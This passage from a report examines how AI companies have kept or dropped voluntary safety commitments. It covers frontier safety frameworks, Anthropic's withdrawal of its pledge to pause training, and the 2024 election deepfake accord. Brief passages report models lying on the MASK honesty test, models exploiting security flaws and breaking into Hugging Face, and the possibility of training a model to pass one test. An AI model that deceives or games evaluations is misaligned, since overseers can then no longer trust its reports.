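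Some experts thought that the newer models had reached the framework's highest level, "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this, saying that it was reviewing the incident and would publish a report. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, believed that the models had reached this level on a plain reading of the framework. But he acknowledged that the definition referred to flaws "of all severity levels", and that it was unclear whether the flaws the models had exploited were serious enough.

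The Seoul commitments provide no way to settle such a disagreement, so the company that wrote the framework also decides what it means.

### Google, xAI and rewritten rules

Gallagher also accuses Google of evasion, in a case that depends on which model the company had tested. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

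A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google's further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model.

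The timing makes that plausible but does not prove it. Google's framework may have required new tests anyway, because a score that nearly triples looks like a material increase whichever model produced it. If Google ran further tests before the launch, it may have followed its framework and only failed to publish the results. Outsiders cannot tell, because Google has not said what the tests were.

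The case against xAI is more straightforward because its rule set a numerical limit. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict beliefs they have expressed. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher counters that dishonesty may matter more in a coding model because it can act on a computer with little supervision. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent.

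If the framework made no exception for coding models, this is the clearest breach of the three. However, the passage that METR quotes describes the thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize", which gave the company some discretion. The 49 per cent score may mean that the newer model is more honest, but a company that needs a score below 50 can also train a model to do well on that particular test.

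xAI had other lapses. Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety documentation it had promised. Grok 4's results on hacking tests also exceeded limits in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published the following month, no longer contained those limits.

That last case is close to Gallagher's third kind of lapse, changing the rules. The main example is Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause training if it could not meet its own safety standards. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, so this was the kind of open revision the Seoul text allows.

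Other companies gave less explanation. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. By August it said only that it might give such experts fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's framework had named three internal councils that helped oversee it, and the 2025 revision replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. The companies had promised in Seoul to explain changes, so failing to explain them breaks that promise whether or not their internal practice changed too.

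Frequent revision also makes companies' compliance harder to check. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Anyone checking whether Anthropic followed its rules for a given model must first work out which version was in force.

Gallagher blames all three kinds of lapse on letting companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made a similar argument in July 2024, predicting that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Events since then support their argument, at least for some companies. But the argument is about the design of the commitment, and misalignment safeguards, for instance, might still work very well at a company that had to install them.

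### Abandoned or handed over to the law

The summits stopped pressing companies about their frameworks around the time legislators took an interest. California now requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and the European Union requires companies with the most advanced models to manage the same kinds of risk. Governments may therefore have moved the Seoul commitments into law, as Bengio had asked, rather than abandoned them.

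Legal deadlines seem to have prompted improvements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. The institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, still thought the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. All five companies had already published frameworks, so these updates did not reduce the number of signatories without one.

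The law also requires less than the companies promised. California lets each company decide most of what its framework contains. In Nolan's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, Johnston describes the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company could comply with a plan that never commits it to stopping, even though it promised in Seoul to stop if it could not control the risk.

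Some companies have responded by writing a second document. Shortly before the California law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this as much thinner than Anthropic's main policy, with risk levels but no binding measures attached to them. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, which uses the same measure of catastrophe as the California law, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A separate legal document is not necessarily evasive, since a lawyer would advise any company to be careful about what it makes enforceable. But it means a company's most detailed promises can remain voluntary, so the company can still drop them.

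It is also unclear how strictly officials will enforce the part that is now law. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July without triggering any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI responded in August by asking California to extend the law to models still in training. The Seoul commitments, made in May 2024, already covered the development of models as well as their release.

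## Anthropic's pledge to pause training

In September 2023 Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. Its central promise was to stop training more powerful models if the company could not make them safe enough. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic openly revised the policy and dropped that promise. People still disagree about whether the promise was a mistake from the start, depended on government action that never came, or became too expensive to keep.

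### The if-then rules of 2023

In the original policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. It placed its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half the tasks in a test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

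Each level required certain security measures before training and further safeguards before release. Anthropic would apply them through a series of if-then rules:

1. It would test for signs of the next level every three months and whenever a model's *effective compute* had grown fourfold. Effective compute measures the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods.
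2. If a model showed those signs and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training.
3. If the measures were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write better tests, update the policy and carry on.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
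5. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic designed the tests to trigger a warning well before a model became dangerous, with a buffer of about six times the effective compute between the two points. If a model fell just short of triggering a warning, its effective compute could increase fourfold before the next test and would still have to increase by another 50% for the model to become dangerous.

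Anthropic committed, in bold type, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models if it became able to build them faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's account of the policy for the British government, says the company was adopting these rules "unilaterally" and calls the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect".

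### When rivals became an excuse

Anthropic's 2023 pledge applied even if pausing alone meant losing ground to rivals. The company said in a footnote that it would judge a model's danger without counting what other companies' models could already do, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It could loosen the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then it would consult governments first.

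Version 2, published in October 2024, added a clause about competitors, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because its models would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

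By late 2024 the pledge was no longer unconditional, but Anthropic kept describing it in much the same way. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody, even with the backing of a powerful state, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep complete records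 of its AI development and systematically test its models' behaviour, but it does not guarantee that these measures will make the system safe.

The old policy made safeguards a condition for training and releasing models, while the new one relies mainly on public reporting. Anthropic will publish a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* of goals for improving its safeguards and publicly grade its own progress, but it describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

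Anthropic will also publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If it decides to proceed with a risky model partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must explain the comparison. If that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

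Version 3.0 requires outside experts to review a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the risk for themselves. A model is "highly capable" if it could automate or dramatically accelerate research as described above. Anthropic's chief executive, its responsible scaling officer, the board or the trust decides whether the public version leaves out that much. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its own procedures.

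Anthropic still promises to delay models in some circumstances, but these now depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
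| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises covers the situation Anthropic gave as its main reason for the rewrite, a rival pressing ahead with weak safeguards. If that rival is close behind, Anthropic has promised no delay. A single careless competitor also releases Anthropic from the promise in the second row.

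Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this reverses the earlier arrangement. Under version 2, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals did not have equivalent ones. Now it starts with weaker promises and strengthens them if its rivals are careful or far behind. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The change affected what it would do about more dangerous future models.

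### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as current. The changelog in that version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) explains each change.

In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it may pause even when none of the competitor commitments requires it. It added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, though the decision remained with the company.

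Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. This made outside review more independent, because under version 3.0 Anthropic only had to consult the trust about reviewers, and the trust could trigger a review only of a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model.

Version 3.4 reduced another check. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance could read the unredacted Risk Reports, and Anthropic had said they could object if the public version hid too much. Anthropic now promises to show the full report to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Its stated reason was that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version.

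Anthropic has met several Roadmap goals. By April it had launched its security research projects and completed a report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. In October it met a goal to find *jailbreaks* better than all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) explains that the company tested an automated system against bounties run between April and September, and finished nearly three months early. In February it had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it could meet this goal. The early finish could mean that a public goal motivated people, or that the goal was easier than Anthropic thought. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which, because the company set the goals and judged the results.

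### The case that the rule was badly designed

Anthropic (2026) argued in its announcement of version 3.0 that the old policy had worked in some ways. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic also said that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, and that it might never be able to build the strongest safeguards alone.

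There is good evidence that the thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

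The same thing happened with the threshold for AI that automates research. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first such threshold, but said ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The rewrite replaced that threshold with a single, higher one. Anthropic then revised the new definition in April and again in July, and acknowledged in the changelog that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that only wanted to get rid of an inconvenient rule would have had little reason to keep revising the definition.

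An if-then rule can still be useful when its threshold is ambiguous. Anthropic could treat a model as dangerous when it could not rule out that the model had become so, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 for this reason. Anthropic says the uncertainty mainly weakened its case that other companies and governments should act.

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, also objected that staff had a reason to argue that a model had not crossed a threshold if declaring it crossed would force the company to pause. Williams and Freund agree that this incentive could have given a misleading picture of the risk. The objection is plausible, but it applies to any rule that disadvantages the people who must report the problem. Companies often deal with this by having somebody else do the reporting, and Anthropic could have kept the pause and had outsiders declare when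 a threshold was crossed.

The evidence that the higher safeguards were impossible is weaker. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. The report describes the top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. But according to Williams and Freund, the next security standard in the old policy corresponded to SL4, one level lower, which would protect weights from theft by states. So the RAND quotation doesn't show that Anthropic could not have met that standard.

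Karnofsky thought that Anthropic's models might well cross the relevant thresholds within about two years, and that the company could not protect them against state-backed attackers by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. But Anthropic had promised to pause in exactly that situation. His argument shows that the pause would have been long and expensive, but it doesn't show that the rule would have failed to reduce risk.

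Anthropic's argument therefore also depends on the premise that pausing alone would leave the world no safer, or even less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In version 3.0, the company argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

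Karnofsky expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. Williams and Freund thought it could have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have spurred others to act. Both views are predictions, because no leading developer had paused alone. Anthropic wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen", referring to a careful company pausing while others moved ahead.

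### The case that governments never arrived

In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic also said it had expected that, by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would coordinate the safeguards that no company could manage alone. Instead, it wrote, governments had moved slowly and had begun to put competitiveness and economic growth ahead of safety. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

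The political change is easy to document. The international summits had moved from safety to action and impact, and Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI. California, New York and the European Union passed laws that drew on company frameworks. The American laws, however, mostly require companies to publish frameworks and follow them. The European code of practice asks companies to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but largely leaves each company to decide what is acceptable.

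However, Anthropic had not made its promise depend on government help. The 2023 policy mentions governments as a source of ideas and as bodies to consult in an emergency, but does not make the pause conditional on their support. Anthropic also described the policy to the British government as unilateral, which suggested that the pause would hold without such support. If the company believed that its promise would work only with government support, it left out the most important condition. The promise would then resemble India's malaria programme, which depended on American insecticide, except that India knew who its sponsor was and had already received the insecticide.

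Critics also question whether Anthropic tried hard enough to involve governments. Williams and Freund argue that if the central problem is, as Anthropic reasons, that no company can safely slow down alone, the company should have pushed harder for strong regulation. They recognise that the political climate made this difficult. A reader whom Mowshowitz quotes argues more bluntly that political will depends partly on what AI companies tell the public, and that governments are less likely to demand a pause if the companies' leaders treat one as impossible.

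### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in the AI safety community, agrees with Anthropic that it was right to abandon the old policy. He wrote that the policy was "obviously unworkable and should have never been published". But he thinks Anthropic should still be held accountable for breaking a promise it had benefited from.

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models against state-backed hackers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, after the rewrite, a board member used the same image to describe what the company no longer wanted to do.

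Most of those conversations were private, but one exchange was public. Somebody complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the passage in bold type and said that the critic could not have read it. He now says he meant only that the policy clearly described where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Drake Thomas, another employee, agrees that critics have taken the comment out of context. The original comment sounded to Mowshowitz like an attack on anyone who questioned whether the policy was a strong commitment.

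Thomas's own view is more damaging to Anthropic than the disputed comment. He wrote that much of the policy's first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, "presented a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the company later took. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and included himself among those who had acted poorly. He also agreed that the policy had helped somewhat to recruit people who cared about safety, though he thought earlier talk of not pushing the frontier of AI had mattered more. Thomas supported the new policy, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its critics' case.

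Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of policies like Anthropic's in 2023, before he joined the company, and says that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted policies that would push companies to improve their safeguards, give regulators practices to copy and build agreement about the risks. Thomas and Habryka say that he has been consistent about this. But that shows only what one of the people behind the idea intended. The public had the policy's text and the statements of Anthropic's staff to go on.

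It is harder to establish how many people relied on the promise. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who made important decisions because of it. Ruben Bloom, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier. Once that assurance no longer held, he said, they pointed to the policy as the reason to trust the company. This is one person's account, but it is specific, and Thomas's admissions make it more believable.

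### Which explanation fits the evidence

Nobody has shown that the pause rule was ever triggered. When Anthropic's models came close to ASL-3, the company had the required safeguards ready, so it never needed to stop training. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

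Anthropic never paused training under the rule, but the threat of a pause may have made staff finish the safeguards in time. Karnofsky thinks that Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks became stronger than it would have been without something like the policy. Still, the company never tested what happens when a leading developer stops, so the pause itself does not fit the definition of a design failure. Anthropic withdrew the pledge because it expected a pause to do more harm than good.

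Anthropic did reserve the right to revise the policy, and in 2023 it said that changes would require board approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved version 3.0 shortly before its publication. But Anthropic had also said it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test. Kaplan told TIME that the company was not making "any kind of U-turn". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, since removing the pledge to pause went far beyond adjusting a test.

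Anthropic also did not use the competitor clause it had added in 2024. The clause would have required it to identify a particular developer that was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become. Anthropic rewrote the rule before reaching that point. Karnofsky conceded that waiting and then invoking the clause would not obviously have been wrong, but he thought the old requirements were already distorting the company's safety work.

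The timing of the internal debate supports the critics on one point. According to Thomas, many employees could see early discussions of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Two months later, Anthropic published version 2.1, which opened by describing a public commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards. For more than a year, outsiders read a firm promise while some of the people responsible for it were working on its replacement. Anthropic may not have decided on the change when it published version 2.1, since large organisations discuss many ideas that they never adopt.

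The long debate also counts against the simplest version of the critics' story, that Anthropic dropped the pledge as soon as a particular model made it inconvenient. The burden on the business was clearly part of the reason, since Karnofsky openly argued for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He believed that a very burdensome policy with small benefits would lose support within the company and elsewhere.

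Anthropic had promised to arrange its finances so that it could survive a pause, so its budgets could help show how seriously it once took the pledge. If the budgets for 2024 and 2025 included money for a pause, the company probably meant to keep the promise and changed its mind. If not, it failed to deliver part of the commitment from the start. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted four shortfalls, including tests that finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, but it did not mention preparations for a pause.

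Anthropic may have been less open about earlier revisions than about version 3.0. The 2025 post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* made that accusation. In March of that year, Anthropic gave up its promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from that level's security standard. Both changes appear in its changelog, but neither came with anything like the public explanation that accompanied version 3.0.

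### Whether candour makes up for the change

Williams and Freund began with a negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the competitor clause to proceed anyway, which would have encouraged it to play down how much risk its models added. Or it could have dropped the pledge, explained why and added other measures. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

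They were less worried than other critics about losing the pledge, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and partly because, they wrote, the commitment had "always been conditional". That is too generous, because for its first year the pledge was about as firm as a voluntary promise can be. As their own footnote shows, the 2023 version allowed loosening only in an extreme emergency, and the exception did not cover ordinary competitors until the 2024 version.

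They also thought that Anthropic could have made more promises that it could keep without depending on anyone else. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff or budget for the Roadmap, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. The example of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests why guaranteeing resources would help, though Anthropic would need to define the amount more clearly than OpenAI did.

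Chris Painter of METR welcomed the public risk reports and safety goals, but told TIME he was concerned about a "frog-boiling" effect. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold could halt development and alert everyone. Without that kind of threshold, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment that prompts alarm.

### A delay without a pledge

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). No rule had publicly required the delay. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

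This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can slow down without having committed to do so. But the 2023 pledge covered training as well as release, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release only. The delay may also have cost the company little. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, which came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, a condition that a six-week delay would hardly meet.

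Anthropic also urged the federal government to provide for pauses in AI training, according to Johnson. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Asking for a rule that binds every company is consistent with what Anthropic said in February about the limits of acting alone. The company was also asking the government for something similar to the pledge it had given up nine months earlier.

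### Competitor clauses at other companies

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But several had already made their safeguards depend on what their rivals did.

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions, but if it announces adjustments as promised, outsiders would at least know when it had used the clause.

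In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that it might not adopt them unless other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic took much the same approach a year later, with far more publicity. The wording did not specify how many other organisations would have to take part or who would decide.

Meta's threshold required that a model "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so whether a model met it depended partly on what competitors had released. If a rival's model could already do the same damage, Meta could conclude that its own did not meet the threshold. Meta would then not have to relax a safeguard or announce an exception, so outsiders might never learn that a competitor's conduct had affected the decision.

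The panel for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index concluded that four of the companies it assessed had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, which shows that the problem extends beyond Anthropic. But weakened and voided pledges leave companies with different obligations. For example, OpenAI's clause still requires the company to keep stronger safeguards than the rival that triggered the clause, whereas Anthropic's current policy requires no delay when a close competitor is careless.

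## The 2024 accord on election deepfakes

At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord promising to act against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Their commitments ran only "through 2024", so the accord ended without anyone having to decide to end it, unlike Anthropic's pledge to pause, which had no end date and which the company had to decide to drop.

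CyberScoop reported that six more companies had joined by May, and the total eventually reached 27. The signatories included AI developers (such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), social networks (such as TikTok, Snap and X), and companies less directly involved with deepfakes (such as the chip designer Arm).

### What the companies promised

In the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), the companies targeted only convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively imitate candidates, election officials and other key people, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. The definition excluded false written statements from chatbots, as well as anything made with research models or with products sold mainly to other businesses.

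They made eight commitments:

1. To develop technology that identifies AI-generated content or shows where a picture or recording came from. This information is called *provenance data*, and it can take the form of a watermark or of signed data attached to the file.
2. To assess their models for the risk of producing deceptive election content.
3. To try to detect such content on their platforms.
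4. To deal "appropriately" with what they detected, for example by labelling it.
5. To share good practice, and explore ways of sharing tools and warning signs.
6. To tell the public how they were handling the problem.
7. To consult outside experts and civil society groups.
8. To support public education about deceptive content.

Much of the accord's wording was noncommittal. Companies committed to "seeking to detect" deceptive content and "working toward" attaching provenance data, and many of the specific measures were only examples of what they might do. None of the eight commitments required a company to stop its tools from imitating candidates. PBS said at the time that the vague terms and lack of binding requirements probably helped attract such a varied group of companies.

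Only the sixth of the eight commitments required reporting. It set no dates or measures, and a company could satisfy it by publishing its policies. The signatories also listed seven broader goals, one of which was to evaluate the results together and learn from them, but none of the commitments required them to do so.

### What the Brennan Center could check

The main outside review is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by a law and policy institute at New York University. Its researchers used three occasions on which companies could report what they had done:

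- In May 2024 Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories asking for details. Eighty-five per cent of the companies provided some information, and on average the replies covered 75 per cent of the commitments.
- In September 2024 the accord's own website published progress updates. Fewer than half of the companies supplied one.
- In December 2024 the Brennan Center asked all 27 companies for more information, and 12 responded.

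ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok reported all three times. Across the three occasions, companies addressed an average of 66.4 per cent of the eight commitments.

For each company, the researchers rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met, or as not applicable if it made no sense for that company. They then combined each company's best ratings from the three occasions. They accepted what companies told them without checking, because the accord gave outsiders no right to audit.

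A rating therefore depends heavily on how well a company described its work. For example, the appendix, the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), gave Google full marks for public education based on its reply to Warner, which mentioned €25 million for media literacy programmes. It rated Google's progress update on the accord's website only "partially met" because the update described the same work in general terms.

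Like the zeros in the White House study, the "not met" ratings are weak evidence of misconduct, because none showed that a company had failed to act. Missing reports accounted for 65.5 per cent of them, and reports that skipped a commitment accounted for the other 34.5 per cent. But the signatories had promised transparency in the accord's sixth commitment, so a company that ignored all these requests gave some reason to doubt that it was keeping that promise, though it might have published its policies elsewhere.

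The Brennan Center's individual ratings (2025) give a better idea of what some companies did. Amazon added invisible watermarks to images from its Titan generator and provided a tool to check for them. The tool recognised only Titan's images, so a voter with a suspicious image would have had to guess which company's software had made it. Adobe attached provenance data to images from its Firefly generator, but told Warner that it did not think detection tools were accurate enough yet. Because Adobe's claim is about the safeguard itself, it is more useful for judging the accord's design than most of the ratings.

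The signatories clearly did part of what they had promised, but nobody can calculate how much, because the accord did not specify how much they had to do and the reviewers had only the companies' own accounts.

### What was still in place in 2026

The evidence from before the November 2026 midterms is uneven, and stronger for some companies than for others.

- **Google** could still identify at least some of its own output. In June 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, posted an image of what looked like a female version of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate. PolitiFact reported that Google's Gemini found that Google AI had generated or edited "most or all of this image". So the detection worked, although Google's tools had also helped to make the picture.
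- **Meta and X** still labelled some AI-generated content but had given up professional fact-checking, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. The accord had never required fact-checkers, though they can help a platform to find deceptive videos.
- **OpenAI and Anthropic**, along with Google, had plans for the midterms, which Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, analysed in June. A plan written in June is only modest evidence of what a company was doing in November. Anthropic's rules in 2024 had prohibited impersonation and the use of its models for political campaigning.
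- **ElevenLabs**, which makes synthetic voices, had the most direct limit on imitating candidates in 2024. It blocked a list of "no go" voices that included active political candidates. The Brennan Center's ratings stop at the end of the accord, so they cannot confirm that the block survived until the midterms, and the same goes for Amazon's watermarks and Adobe's provenance data.

In Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies*, an open letter dated 17 June 2026, 24 civil society organisations wrote that several platforms had "rolled back their election-related programs" over the previous year and a half, a period that begins at about the time the accord ended. But the letter refers to election programmes in general, many of which had nothing to do with AI. The organisations also acknowledged that some companies' stated policies might already meet many of their demands. They were mainly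 worried about whether companies enforced those policies.

Some of the retreat had also begun before the accord ended. Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker* lists a September 2024 New York Times report that Meta had no election "war room" that year and had stepped back from other election policies.

### AI-generated ads in the midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. Its counts for 2026 were far higher.

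| Count published in 2026 | Ads identified | Estimated spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| October (ads up to 11 October) | 220 | Over $137 million | 27% |

The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the third comes from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

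The number of labelled ads rose from about 16 in May to about 59 in October, so campaigns had not stopped disclosing their use of AI. Unlabelled ads rose much faster, from about 17 to about 161.

The researchers found ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for signs of AI in the footage. They warned that these methods missed many ads. The methods probably also make disclosure look more common than it was, because a search for disclaimers finds every kind of labelled ad, while an unlabelled ad with no obvious flaws may escape notice. Part of the fall from 48 to 27 per cent could have come from the researchers getting better at spotting unlabelled ads.

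The ads used AI for things ranging from a stock shot of a handshake to a fake version of an opponent. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, describes one from Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, in which an AI-generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. In another, from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, a fake Talarico read out social media posts that the real one had written years earlier. That ad had a label in small type in a corner of the screen.

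### Why the rise doesn't settle whether the accord worked

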